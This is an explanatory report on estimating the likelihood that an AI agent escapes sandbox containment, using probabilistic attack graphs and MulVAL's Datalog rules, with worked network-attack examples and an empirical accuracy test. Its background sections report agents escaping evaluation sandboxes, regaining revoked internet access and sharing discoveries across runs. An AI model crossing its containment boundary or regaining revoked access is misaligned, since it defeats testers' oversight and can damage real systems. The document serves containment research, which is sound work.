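# Using attack graphs to estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape containment

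## What containment and attack graphs are

An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could combine flaws and permissions in a computer network, step by step, to reach a target. Security researchers have drawn these graphs for company networks since the late 1990s, and many also attach probabilities to the steps to estimate how likely a break-in is. An AI agent is a model that runs commands, edits files and calls other programs. Its testers keep it in an isolated environment while they find out what it can do, and they would like a similar estimate of how likely it is to escape.

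### Containment and escape

To find out whether a model can break into a server, a tester has to let it try, and cannot be sure beforehand how capable it is or what it will attempt. Without isolation, the attempt could affect real systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tools to isolate such tests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main concern at the time of release in 2025, though AISI was already running some tests in which the agent's task was to escape.

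Engineers call this sort of isolated environment a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a sandbox as limiting the files, tools and networks that an agent can reach. The evaluation environment is all the machines, network connections and tools in which the agent runs during a test. Containment means that the agent can affect only what its testers intend to expose.

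AISI sorts the parts of the boundary along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model may call and whether it may execute code at all. The host axis covers the physical or virtual machine underneath, which the agent should be unable to take over. The network axis covers contact with outside systems, including the internet. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation explains that in Inspect, its open-source testing framework, the main program handles the model's requests and passes risky work, such as shell commands, into the sandbox. The channel between the main program and the sandbox is also part of the boundary, since an agent might one day try to attack the main program through it.

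An escape occurs when an agent reaches a system, network or privilege outside the intended boundary. The cause may be a software flaw or a configuration mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got out through flaws in shared infrastructure, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that got out through an internet connection left open by mistake. An escape counts as one whether or not the agent intended it. The instructions for Anthropic's models said that they had no internet access, and the models mostly took the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

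An agent's intentions affect how often escapes happen. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) separates inner protections, which are constraints that training puts on the agent's behaviour, from outer protections, which are constraints built into the environment. Attack graphs describe the outer protections. The paper argues that an evaluation environment must be more secure than the target inside it. For example, an agent told to attack a carefully checked cryptographic library may find it easier to defeat the ordinary Linux system the test runs on.

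### Flaws, exploits and privileges

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is an action that uses a vulnerability to gain access or privilege. A privilege is a right to do something on a machine, and users can have different levels of privilege. A regular user can run programs and open some files, while a user with full privileges, often called root, controls the machine completely.

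The CVE catalogue gives each known vulnerability a public identifier, such as CVE-2006-3747 for a flaw in the Apache web server. Analysts use the identifier to look up the flaw's properties in the US National Vulnerability Database. Neither the software's maker nor its defenders know about a zero-day vulnerability, so it has no fix and no catalogue entry.

### A network of three machines

*Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (2016), a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains what attack graphs are used for. Analysts want to know how far an intruder starting from a given place could compromise a network's important machines. Traditionally, they find out by using a red team, a group of professionals who attack the network with the owner's permission. NIST considers these exercises effective but slow and laborious, and seeks a method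 that can use vulnerability scans instead.

In *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, Ammann, Pamula and colleagues define an attack path as a chain of exploits in which each exploit sets up the next. The attack graph is the set of all possible paths. Interest in likelihood is about as old as attack graphs themselves. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler proposed in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* to identify the paths that have a high probability of success or take little effort.

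*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011, NIST Interagency Report 7788) uses a small example that recurs in this literature. An attacker at a workstation (machine 0) wants full privileges on a database server (machine 2). The database server and a file server (machine 1) are behind a firewall. The file server offers file transfer (ftp), secure shell (ssh) and remote shell (rsh). Both ssh and rsh let a user run commands from another machine. The database server offers ftp and rsh. The firewall allows ftp, ssh and rsh traffic from the workstation to both servers and blocks everything else.

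The graph has two kinds of node. Conditions are facts about the network, for instance that the workstation can reach the file server's ssh service, or that the attacker has a regular user's privileges on machine 1. Some hold from the start and others become true only after an exploit succeeds. The exploits in the example are of four types:

- a buffer overflow against the ssh service, in which the attacker makes a program write past the end of a block of memory and so gets to run code on the file server;
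- an upload through a flaw in ftp, which plants a list of trusted machines on a server;
- a remote shell login, which needs no password once that trust exists;
- a second buffer overflow, run locally on the database server, which turns regular privileges into full ones.

Singhal and Ou write each exploit with the machines it involves, so rsh(1,2) stands for a remote shell login from the file server to the database server. The remote shell works as designed, and the attacker takes advantage of the trust it grants. An attack graph therefore includes ordinary services as well as flaws, so an administrator cannot remove every exploit by installing patches.

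Three paths lead to the goal. Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Measuring Security Risk of Networks Using Attack Graphs*, use the same network to examine what an administrator could do about these paths. They suppose that no patch exists for the ftp flaw or the overflows, and that the workstation needs ftp and some form of shell access to each server. The database server offers only the remote shell, so that connection has to stay. The remaining choice is whether to block ssh or rsh between the workstation and the file server.

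| Path | Steps | If the firewall blocks ssh to the file server | If the firewall blocks rsh to the file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through ssh | Overflow on the file server; upload to the database server; remote shell login there; local overflow | Closed | Open |
| Through rsh | Upload to the file server; remote shell login there; upload to the database server; remote shell login there; local overflow | Open | Closed |
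| Direct | Upload to the database server; remote shell login there; local overflow | Open | Open |

Either block closes one path and leaves two open, including the direct path, which doesn't pass through the file server. All three paths end with the local overflow on the database server, so a patch for that flaw, if one existed, would protect the target completely.

### AND, OR and monotonicity

Wang, Singhal and Jajodia define the graph's arrows formally in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*. An arrow runs from a condition to each exploit that requires it, and from an exploit to each condition it brings about. No arrow joins two exploits or two conditions directly. In symbols, the graph is G(E ∪ C, require ∪ imply), where E is the set of exploits, C is the set of conditions, require ⊆ C × E and imply ⊆ E × C.

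Requirements combine by AND, so an exploit is possible only when all of its required conditions hold. To upload the list of trusted machines from the file server to the database server, the attacker needs both a working ftp service on the target and a regular user's privileges on the file server. Ways of reaching a condition combine by OR, so any one of them is enough. The attacker can gain those privileges on the file server through either the ssh overflow or the remote shell, and the next steps are the same either way. Some attack graphs omit the conditions and draw arrows only between exploits. Wang and colleagues point out that this is ambiguous, because two arrows into an exploit could mean that the attacker needs both predecessors or just one of them.

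A further assumption, called monotonicity, is that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained. This keeps the graph to a manageable size, because it needs to record only which exploits depend on which conditions, not the order in which the attacker gained privileges. In the three-machine network, for example, an attacker who controls the database server could attack the file server from there. The attacker would only gain a privilege they already have, so Wang and colleagues leave this loop out of the graph.

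Early methods enumerated every state the network could be in, and the computation required grew exponentially with the number of machines. With monotonicity, the growth is polynomial, and Singhal and Ou cite work that produced graphs for tens of thousands of machines within a minute, not counting the time to draw them. MulVAL, the open-source tool they use for their own examples, also records dependencies instead of listing every path.

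Assuming monotonicity makes the model somewhat less realistic. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that methods built on this assumption cannot represent some real situations. An exploit may crash a service that a later step needs, or a defender may notice the intrusion and revoke the attacker's access. In 2026, OpenAI's staff revoked credentials that agents had obtained, though the agents later regained access to the internet. The assumption is mostly cautious, because the modelled attacker keeps access that a real one might lose.

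### Possible and probable

With a graph of this kind, a network counts as insecure if any path reaches the target and secure if none does. The three-machine network is insecure by this test whether ssh is blocked, rsh is blocked or neither is, so the test doesn't help an administrator choose between the two blocks. Singhal and Ou trace this limitation to an assumption that an attacker can always exploit a vulnerability, and write that attack graphs show "what is possible without any indication of what is likely".

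The exploits differ in difficulty. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia judge that the upload and the remote shell login take little time for someone who knows the trick, while a buffer overflow takes much more skill and trial and error. The direct path is therefore the easiest of the three, the path through rsh is slightly harder, and the path through ssh is the hardest because it contains a second overflow. They add that the easiest path alone does not determine an attacker's chance of success, since an attacker with three routes has a better chance than an attacker with one. Noel and colleagues give each exploit a range of likelihoods, simulate the network, and find that blocking rsh is the better choice. This fits the ranking by effort, because blocking rsh removes the easier of the two routes through the file server.

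An attack graph can omit possible attack paths if the scan behind it missed a flaw. According to an InformIT chapter on TVA, another tool for building attack graphs, TVA finds all attack paths through a network "given the completeness of scan data".

### What a number for containment would have to mean

In *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, Wang, Islam and colleagues interpret the probabilities in an attack graph as fractions of the attackers who try to compromise a network in some period. The probability of an exploit is the fraction who can and will carry it out once its conditions hold, and the probability of reaching the target is the fraction who reach it. In an evaluation environment, testers instead run one agent, or several copies of it, repeatedly. The nearest equivalent is a fraction of runs, which has no definite value until the testers specify much more about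 the evaluation.

They have to say which agent they mean and what instructions it has, because what an AI model can do may differ from what it will do. O'Rahilly and Kaviani, who work on safeguards at the AI developer Anthropic, put recent versions of its Claude models into deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful for the task outside. The models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, lowered the rate by up to 96%. Such an instruction changes what the agent does without fixing any flaw in the sandbox, so a graph of the sandbox alone would not change.

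AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found that success depended on the model and the type of weakness, and rose with the amount of text the model could produce while working on the problem. An estimate of how likely an agent is to escape with a small text budget therefore doesn't apply to the same agent with a large one.

The chance of an escape also depends on the number of runs. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs for unintended internet access and found incidents involving six of them. Over a programme of that size, even a very small chance per run can make at least one escape likely, so the chance per run differs from the chance for the whole programme. Testers also cannot simply assume that runs are independent, because in the OpenAI case agents in separate runs passed discoveries to each other.

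The configuration is the last thing to specify. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) treat the boundary as one component of an experiment, alongside the system under test, the monitoring and the means of intervention. They treat residual risk, meaning whatever the controls leave uncovered, as a separate component. In their view, evidence from a sandbox supports claims only about the conditions that the experimenters modelled and measured. Those conditions can be narrow, since a single firewall rule changed which paths existed in the three-machine network.

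The question is whether we can use an attack graph of an evaluation environment to estimate the fraction of runs in which a specific agent, with a given budget and instructions, gets past a given boundary, and the chance that this happens at least once in a programme of a given length.

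## How MulVAL derives attack paths

MulVAL (short for "multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis") is an open-source program that takes a description of a computer network and works out what an attacker could do there. In the early 2000s, administrators read new vulnerability reports one by one and judged which mattered on their own network. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) built MulVAL to automate that judgement.

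The original MulVAL program finds attack paths but doesn't calculate their probabilities, which later methods add. A path that MulVAL misses adds nothing to the estimate, so the estimated likelihood of escape depends on the facts and rules used to build the graph.

### The six inputs

MulVAL stores its inputs in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. A Datalog fact consists of a relation and, in brackets, the things it relates. For example, `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` means that machines on the internet can contact port 80 of the web server over TCP. Words that start with a lower-case letter name particular things, while words that start with a capital are variables, which can stand for anything.

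| Input | What it describes | Who or what supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | Known vulnerabilities and their effects | A scanner on each machine, and a public database | `vulExists(webServer, 'CVE-2002-0392', httpd)` |
| Host configuration | The services, programs and shared files on each machine | The scanner | `networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache)` |
| Network configuration | Which machines can contact which others | A firewall management tool | `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` |
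| Principals | People and their accounts | The administrator | `hasAccount(sysAdmin, webServer, root)` |
| Interaction | How attacks work and how ordinary software behaves | Rules that come with MulVAL | See the next part |
| Policy | Who may do what with which data | The administrator | `allow(Everyone, read, webPages)` |

The scanner recognises flaws on a machine using definitions in a standard format, OVAL, but these definitions do not cover what an attacker could gain from a flaw. MulVAL gets the effects of each flaw from ICAT, a NIST database and the predecessor of the National Vulnerability Database. ICAT records whether an attacker can exploit the flaw across a network or needs access to the machine first. It also records the consequence, which may be a loss of confidentiality, a loss of integrity, a denial of service (such as a crash) or privilege escalation, where the attacker gains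 privileges they should not have. For the flaw in the table, the resulting fact is `vulProperty('CVE-2002-0392', remoteExploit, privilegeEscalation)`.

The network configuration lists the connections that the firewalls, routers and switches together allow, without describing the individual devices. The administrator also tells MulVAL where each item of data is stored, so a policy can refer to "the project plan" without naming a folder.

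The policy lists what is allowed and prohibits everything else. MulVAL reports anything an attacker could do that is not on the list. To use MulVAL on an evaluation environment, testers would have to write the intended boundary as a list of this kind, and MulVAL could then report only escapes that cross the boundary as written.

### How a rule produces a new privilege

A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. If all of the conditions are true, so is the conclusion. One of the shortest rules in the 2005 paper covers movement from one machine to another. Its conclusion, `netAccess`, means that a person P can contact machine H2 through some protocol and port. Its conditions are `execCode`, meaning that P can already run code on another machine, H1, and `hacl`, meaning that the network lets H1 contact H2 in that way.

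The rule for attacking a network service has five conditions: a program on the machine has a vulnerability, an attacker can exploit that vulnerability remotely to gain privileges, the program runs as a network service under some account, a person can contact the service, and that person is malicious. When all five hold, MulVAL derives that the attacker can run any code on the machine with the privileges of that account. This result is also a condition of the shorter rule above, so MulVAL can apply the two rules in turn to derive a path in which the attacker takes over one machine, uses it to contact another, and takes over that one too.

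The 2005 version of MulVAL has 24 rules. Some describe exploits, and others describe how one privilege leads to another. For example, an attacker who can run code as a user can open that user's files, and an attacker who can alter a user's programs can run code as that user once the user opens one of them. The rules describe general types of attack, so a newly reported vulnerability needs new facts but usually no new rule.

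Xinming Ou, MulVAL's main developer, describes the rules in his doctoral thesis, *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis* (Ou, 2005), and includes a feature of a system only if it affects the conditions or results of a known type of attack. The rules leave out a program's memory layout, for example, although that layout can determine whether a buffer overflow works. Ou assumes that a specialist has already studied the flaw and recorded its effect. MulVAL combines known types of attack across machines, but it can't discover a new way to break into a single machine. This matters for containment because part of the boundary may lie inside one machine, between the agent's processes and the operating system. A rule can represent a way across that boundary only after someone has worked out what crossing it requires.

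Where detail is missing, the rules usually favour the attacker. In Ou's example, an attacker replaces a program with a malicious version. The rule assumes that a user will run it, although in practice they might never do so, perhaps because they never start programs from its folder. Ou accepts that this produces false alarms and leaves the administrator to decide whether a reported path is realistic.

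### A worked example from 2005

Ou and colleagues tried MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. A public web server was between two firewalls, and a file server and a group of identical workstations were behind the inner one. The workstations loaded their programs from the file server so that administrators had to update each program only once.

The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations. Three were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and an attacker needed access to the machine to exploit them. Only trusted users had that access. The fourth was in libpng, a library for handling images, and an attacker could exploit it remotely. MulVAL reported that the libpng flaw violated the policy, and the administrators patched it. They could leave the kernel flaws unpatched, which avoided restarting machines that had been running for months. In an evaluation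 environment, the kernel flaws would need attention too, because an agent under test can usually run code from the start and its testers can't assume that it is trustworthy.

To show a longer attack, the paper then supposes that the scanner had found two other flaws, one in the web server's httpd program and one in mountd, a file-sharing service on the file server. Both allow a remote attacker to gain privileges. The policy lets anyone read the web pages, lets users read and change the project plan, and lets administrators do anything. MulVAL reaches a violation in the following steps:

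1. The attacker is on the internet, and the outer firewall allows traffic from there to port 80 of the web server. The attacker can therefore contact httpd.
2. Because httpd has a remotely exploitable flaw and runs under the account apache, the attacker can run code on the web server as apache.
3. The network lets the web server contact mountd on the file server, so the attacker can now contact it as well.
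4. The flaw in mountd, which runs with full privileges, gives the attacker full privileges on the file server.
5. With those privileges, the attacker can change any file on the file server, including the programs that the workstations load.
6. When someone on a workstation runs an altered program, the attacker gains control of the workstation.
7. The project plan is on the workstation, so the attacker can read it. The policy does not allow this.

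MulVAL found three violations: the attacker could read the project plan, change it, and change the web pages. Neither of the two flaws is on the workstation that holds the plan, so an administrator who checked only that machine would miss the danger. The sixth step requires only ordinary file sharing and a person who runs a program, not a software flaw.

The suggested repair is to move the web pages onto the web server and block connections from the web server's part of the network to the internal part. With its pages stored locally, the web server no longer needs the file server. The block removes the connection in step 3, so every later step fails. Ou and colleagues reran MulVAL on the new configuration and found no violation. The repair doesn't patch either flaw, so an attacker could still take over the web server but would get no further.

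The same method can test a network against flaws that nobody has discovered yet, if the analyst adds an invented vulnerability to the facts.

### Why the number of steps stays manageable

Before MulVAL, Sheyner and colleagues built attack graphs with a model checker, a program that searches every sequence of changes a system can go through for one that breaks a stated property. Each node in their graph is a snapshot of the whole network, described by n true-or-false variables, so there are 2ⁿ possible snapshots.

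The growth was already severe on small examples. Ou reports that the first example in Sheyner's work had three machines and took about five seconds. A larger one, with two more machines and twice as many types of attack, took two hours. The number of possible snapshots rose from 2⁹¹ to 2²²⁹, although the attacker could reach only 101 of them in the small example and 6,190 in the large one. The model checker ran for five minutes of the two hours, and building the graph took the rest. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the finished graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

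Much of this growth comes from tracking the order of events, which MulVAL can ignore because of monotonicity. If an attacker can take over two web servers independently, a graph of snapshots needs a separate path for each order in which the attacker could do so. MulVAL records one fact for each server, and both facts stay true for the rest of the analysis.

If a relation has k arguments and the input names n different things, MulVAL can derive at most nᵏ facts of that kind. The rules fix k, so this limit is a polynomial in n. MulVAL runs its rules in XSB, a logic programming system that stores each result and never calculates it twice. Some rules form loops. For example, an attacker who can run code as a user can alter that user's programs, and an attacker who can alter those programs can run code as the user. An ordinary Prolog system could repeat this loop forever, but XSB uses its stored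 results to detect the repetition and stop.

Ou and colleagues timed the 2005 version on simulated networks, using a desktop PC of the period. It analysed 200 machines in 0.22 seconds, 1,000 machines in 3.85 seconds and 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds. Doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 machines roughly quadrupled the time, which fits growth with the square of the number of machines. Collecting the facts took longer, with the scanner needing 236 seconds on a typical machine, but it can run on every machine at the same time. Most evaluation environments are probably far smaller than 2,000 machines, so computing time is unlikely to prevent testers from using MulVAL on them.

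To keep this speed, MulVAL has to simplify attacks in which one step rules out another. In an example from Ou, an attacker could either crash a file server or plant a malicious program there for others to run. The second attack works only if the server has not crashed, but adding that condition to the rule in Datalog would mean that the attacker has no way to crash the server, which is false. MulVAL omits the condition, on the assumption that a sensible attacker would leave the server running. If the attacker can plant the program only by crashing the server, MulVAL reports an attack that would fail.

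### TVA and NetSPA

Two other tools of the same period also avoid snapshots of the whole network. TVA, from George Mason University, draws exploits and conditions as in the three-machine example, and builds the graph backwards from the attacker's goal so that it contains only relevant exploits. NetSPA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, groups together conditions that make the same attacks possible. This reduces the number of arrows, but the graphs contain many loops and are hard to read. Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, compare the tools as follows, where N is the number of machines:

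| Tool | What a node represents | Growth in computation | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheyner's toolkit | The state of the whole network | Exponential | Yes |
| TVA | An exploit or a condition | N³ | No |
| NetSPA | Access to a machine, a prerequisite or a vulnerability | N log N | No |
| MulVAL | A fact or one use of a rule | Between N² and N³ | Yes |

NetSPA has the slowest growth of the four, but MulVAL has the advantage that researchers can obtain it and add their own rules. Ou and colleagues also argue that TVA appears to need a handwritten model of each exploit, which limits its use when new vulnerabilities appear every day.

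### Logical attack graphs

The first version of MulVAL could print individual attack paths but not a complete graph. The number of separate paths can grow exponentially even when the number of facts does not, because each choice between two routes can double the number of paths. This happened on a real network of only 20 machines. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, solved the problem by recording every use of a rule during the analysis and joining the records into one graph, which they named a logical attack graph. It has three kinds of node:

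- primitive facts, which come straight from the input, such as a connection that the firewall allows;
- derived facts, which are the results of rules, such as the ability to run code on the web server;
- derivation nodes, each of which records one use of a rule.

Formally, the graph is (N_r, N_p, N_d, E, L, G). N_r is the set of derivation nodes, N_p the set of primitive facts and N_d the set of derived facts. L gives each node its label, and G is the derived fact that represents the attacker's goal. The edges satisfy E ⊂ (N_r × (N_p ∪ N_d)) ∪ (N_d × N_r). An arrow runs from a derived fact to each use of a rule that can produce it, and from each use of a rule to the facts it needs. The arrows therefore point from a result back to its causes, the opposite direction to those in Wang, Singhal and Jajodia's graphs.

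Derivation nodes act as AND nodes, and derived facts act as OR nodes. In the 2006 version of the web server example, the attacker can change files on the file server either by exploiting the flaw in mountd or by using file-sharing settings that give the web server write permission. The ability to change files therefore has two derivations, and patching mountd removes only one. Both depend on control of the web server, so an administrator can trace the arrows from either derivation back to that earlier step.

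Ou and colleagues prove that the graph for N machines has size O(N²), meaning that it grows no faster than the square of N. The bound comes from the rule with the most possible combinations of machines, which is the short rule for moving from H1 to H2. H1 and H2 can each be any of the N machines, so this rule has on the order of N² combinations. The number of rules is fixed and no other rule has more combinations, so the whole analysis takes on the order of N² steps. Each step creates one derivation node. If no rule has more than m conditions, D steps create at most mD + 1 facts, so the number of derivation nodes and the number of facts both grow no faster than N².

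The researchers tested the program on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines. The hardest case was a network in which every machine could contact every other. Computing time grew slightly faster than the square of the number of machines, because looking up nodes takes longer in a large table, and at 1,000 machines the program nearly filled the computer's one gigabyte of memory. When all traffic passed through a central machine, the number of derived facts stayed the same however many machines the researchers added, because the only path led from the attacker to the centre and then to the target.

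Sheyner's toolkit took about 15 minutes to produce a graph for a network of 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each, and the graph had 10 million edges. In a direct comparison on similar networks, the toolkit's computing time rose exponentially while MulVAL's stayed very short. MulVAL ran on a faster computer, so the exact size of the gap is not reliable, but the difference in hardware does not explain the exponential growth.

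A logical attack graph can still contain loops. In the example, full control of the file server lets the attacker change its files, and changing its files could give full control. An arrow that makes a privilege one of its own causes adds nothing to the explanation. But some arrows that close a loop also belong to attack paths, so it would be wrong to remove them all. Ou and colleagues describe a test that distinguishes the useless arrows from the useful ones, but they had not yet built it into the program.

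### What the original rules leave out

The 2005 rules cover vulnerabilities that give an attacker more privileges and vulnerabilities that cause a denial of service. Ou and colleagues counted 202 OVAL definitions for Red Hat Linux, of which 169 were of these types, so they report 84% coverage. This is the share of known flaws that the rules cover, not how often the predicted attacks would work. The share also depends on the collection of flaws, and Ou puts it at about 70% for the whole National Vulnerability Database.

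MulVAL's original rules leave out flaws that only leak or alter information, because ICAT did not record which information an attacker could read or change. This could matter for containment. If a flaw exposes only a password, the rules derive no further step from it, even though the password might give access to the next machine.

MulVAL's description of the network lists the two ends of each possible connection but not the route between them, so MulVAL can't work out who could eavesdrop on the traffic. It can't represent an attacker who forges a message's source address either. Stan and colleagues add that the original rules mostly cover software flaws and give little coverage to flaws in the design of network protocols. The rules also can't describe wireless links or the shared cables that connect industrial equipment.

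An analyst can fill many of these gaps by changing the rules. Ou illustrates this with privilege separation, a defence in which a powerful program passes data from the network to a helper process with very few privileges. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the helper gains little. Ou adds one condition to the rule for remote attacks, so it applies only to programs without this protection. The scanner then has to report which programs have it, but the other rules stay the same.

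### Later extensions

By early 2022, Tayouri and colleagues had found 938 publications that mention MulVAL. Only 38 of these extended it, and 21 contained new rules for attacks. Together with the original work, they provide 257 sets of rules, each describing one way to carry out an attack. More than half come from three papers. One, by Stan and colleagues, added the layout of the physical network, wireless and industrial connections, and attacks such as forging addresses. The other two cover networked 3D printers and machine-learning systems. Other extensions deal with cloud computing, Windows permissions and infected USB drives.

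The survey compares these rules with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The rules cover 42 of its 205 techniques for attacks on organisations, or about 20%. Coverage is best for gaining initial access (5 of 9 techniques) and stealing credentials (7 of 14). The rules cover only 3 of the 37 techniques for evading defences and none of the 16 for communicating with compromised machines. The covered techniques tend to be popular ones, and account for 34% of the links the catalogue records between attacker groups and techniques.

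The 20% figure overstates coverage in one respect, because a technique counts as covered if the rules describe a single way of carrying it out. Tayouri and colleagues conclude that MulVAL is not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk. Combining all the published rules would also take work, because some are duplicates and the same word can have different meanings in different papers. For example, "user" may refer to a person in one set of rules and to an account on a machine in another.

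Researchers have continued to extend the method to new subjects. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) applies it to the outside code and services that software depends on, and *ATAG* (2025) adds rules for applications built from AI agents. Other research tries to automate the writing of rules, which experts have traditionally done by hand. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains* (2026) converts written reports about real attacks into Datalog-style rules.

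*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, to help write MulVAL rules before the analysis. During the analysis, three ordinary scanners collected the facts and MulVAL derived the paths without a language model. Stevanovic and Wachter tested the system on 54 tasks from CyBench, a set of security exercises in which the participant must break into a deliberately weakened program. They already knew which types of vulnerability each task required, so they could check whether the graphs included them.

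MulVAL found a path to the goal in all 54 tasks, and the whole process took a median of 24.9 seconds. The paths included every type of vulnerability that the solution required in 28 tasks, some of the types in 2, and none in the other 24. On average, 83.9% of the paths in a graph involved none of the required types, though some of these may be real alternatives that the designers of the exercise did not intend. In the 24 tasks with none, MulVAL correctly reported that an attacker could succeed, but the graph did not contain the known solution. A probability based on such a graph would describe different attacks from the one known to work.

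Stevanovic and Wachter name several possible causes. A scanner may miss a flaw, the conversion into Datalog may lose or mislabel it, or the rules may not cover that type of attack. They checked the web rules by hand but did not measure the accuracy of individual rules, so their results do not show how much of the error came from the language models.

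## How MulVAL's predictions compared with real attacks

A MulVAL graph predicts which machines in a network an attacker could take over. Testing those predictions requires attacking the network and recording what happens. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of attacks by two professional teams. They knew of no earlier test of an attack graph tool against observed attacks.

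MulVAL predicted the attacks poorly. The teams took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to take over, but only 8% of those it had classed as possible.

### The exercise

The exercise took place in November 2012 in a cyber range, a collection of virtual machines built for security training and experiments. The researchers monitored 199 of the range's more than one thousand machines, which formed the networks of eight fictitious organisations. These networks ranged from a few computers to several sub-networks with firewalls between them. The machines ran many versions of Windows and Linux with common office and server software. Much of this software was out of date because the teams needed enough flaws to make the exercise worthwhile.

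Scripts simulated office staff by sending emails, visiting websites and opening files in patterns based on the computer records of 17 real people. They also clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

Researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency made up one team, and specialists from the Swedish Armed Forces made up the other. They had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the eight networks, using only public tools and publicly known exploits. Together they logged 134 attempts to break in and gained root or equivalent privileges on 40 machines.

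The researchers gave MulVAL an unusually good description of the network. They took most of it from the files used to build the range, and worked out the permitted connections from the firewall settings. People testing an AI agent would have the same advantage in an environment they had built themselves. To get a reliable list of vulnerabilities, the researchers ran Nexpose, a commercial scanner, repeatedly. They also specified which machines had scripted users, so that MulVAL could include attacks that rely on tricking someone.

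MulVAL then searched for every way an attacker on the range's simulated internet could run code on the 199 machines. It produced 495,360 attack paths of up to 60 steps.

### Predictions and outcomes

The comparison covers root privileges only:

| MulVAL's prediction | Teams gained root | Teams did not gain root | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

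MulVAL classified 91 of the 199 machines correctly, or 46%. It predicted only 6 of the 40 successful attacks.

The teams did not take over 74 of the machines that MulVAL classed as possible. These failures are hard to interpret, because the teams may have lacked time or luck and another team might have succeeded on some of the machines. On these machines the teams typically guessed passwords, emailed malware or attacked web applications, and they rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's paths. Sometimes they scanned a machine and found nothing worth trying.

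The 34 machines where attackers gained root despite a prediction of "impossible" are clearer errors, since one successful attack disproves that prediction. This kind of error is also more serious for containment, because testers could take the absence of a path as evidence that the boundary holds. Even with probabilities added to the graph, the calculated chance of gaining root on those machines would have been zero.

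### Where the errors came from

The teams took over all 34 machines through flaws that Nexpose had not reported. The seven flaws were not new; their CVE identifiers date from 1999 to 2010. The teams used one of them, the Windows flaw CVE-2008-4250, to take over 24 machines. More than half of all successful attacks depended on this one flaw, so the 29% figure could have been very different with another scanner or mix of machines.

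The researchers next added the missing flaws by hand and reran the analysis. This corrected only 7 of the 34 predictions. For the other 27 machines, MulVAL now found a way to run code, but not as root.

The remaining error came from MulVAL's assumption that any remote exploit gives the attacker the privileges of an unspecified ordinary user, which it calls `someUser`, and that only local exploits lead to root. All seven missed flaws can give an attacker full control immediately. The US National Vulnerability Database listed six of them as having full impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which was a strong hint. The web server example from 2005 avoided this problem because its input specified that the vulnerable file-sharing service ran with full privileges.

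The same assumption also affected the correct predictions. With the corrected scan, MulVAL predicted 13 of the 40 successful attacks, but none of its paths matched what the teams had done. Each path included an extra step to get from `someUser` to root, or reused a root account from elsewhere in the graph. In a probabilistic version of the graph, an unnecessary step could make an attack look harder than it is.

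When the researchers also corrected the privileges, MulVAL predicted all 40 attacks according to the paper's results section, or all but one according to its conclusion. The corrections show where the errors came from, but they aren't evidence that MulVAL could have predicted the attacks in advance, because the researchers knew which flaws to add only after seeing which ones the teams used.

A simpler correction that requires less hindsight is to count a machine as lost if the attacker can run code on it with any privileges. With the missing flaws added, this rule also catches all 40 machines. However, it flags the vast majority of the 159 machines that the teams failed to take over, so it does little to separate weak machines from strong ones.

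### Objections to the test

Sommestad and Sandström acknowledge that the attacking teams did not represent everyone who threatens a company, since they included no malware writers or angry employees. But they argue that the teams were a fair match for MulVAL, because both relied on publicly known flaws. They also argue that a good prediction for one type of attacker should at least be a useful guide to another.

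The teams' identity affects the 8% success rate on machines that MulVAL classed as possible, but it does not account for the 34 missed machines. Holm and Helgeson (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, ran automated attack programs in a cyber range for 1,700 hours. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, Caldera 7% and Infection Monkey none. One attacker's success rate is therefore a poor guide to another's. AI agents add to this range of attackers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a test on a live university network, an agent called ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of ten human professionals.

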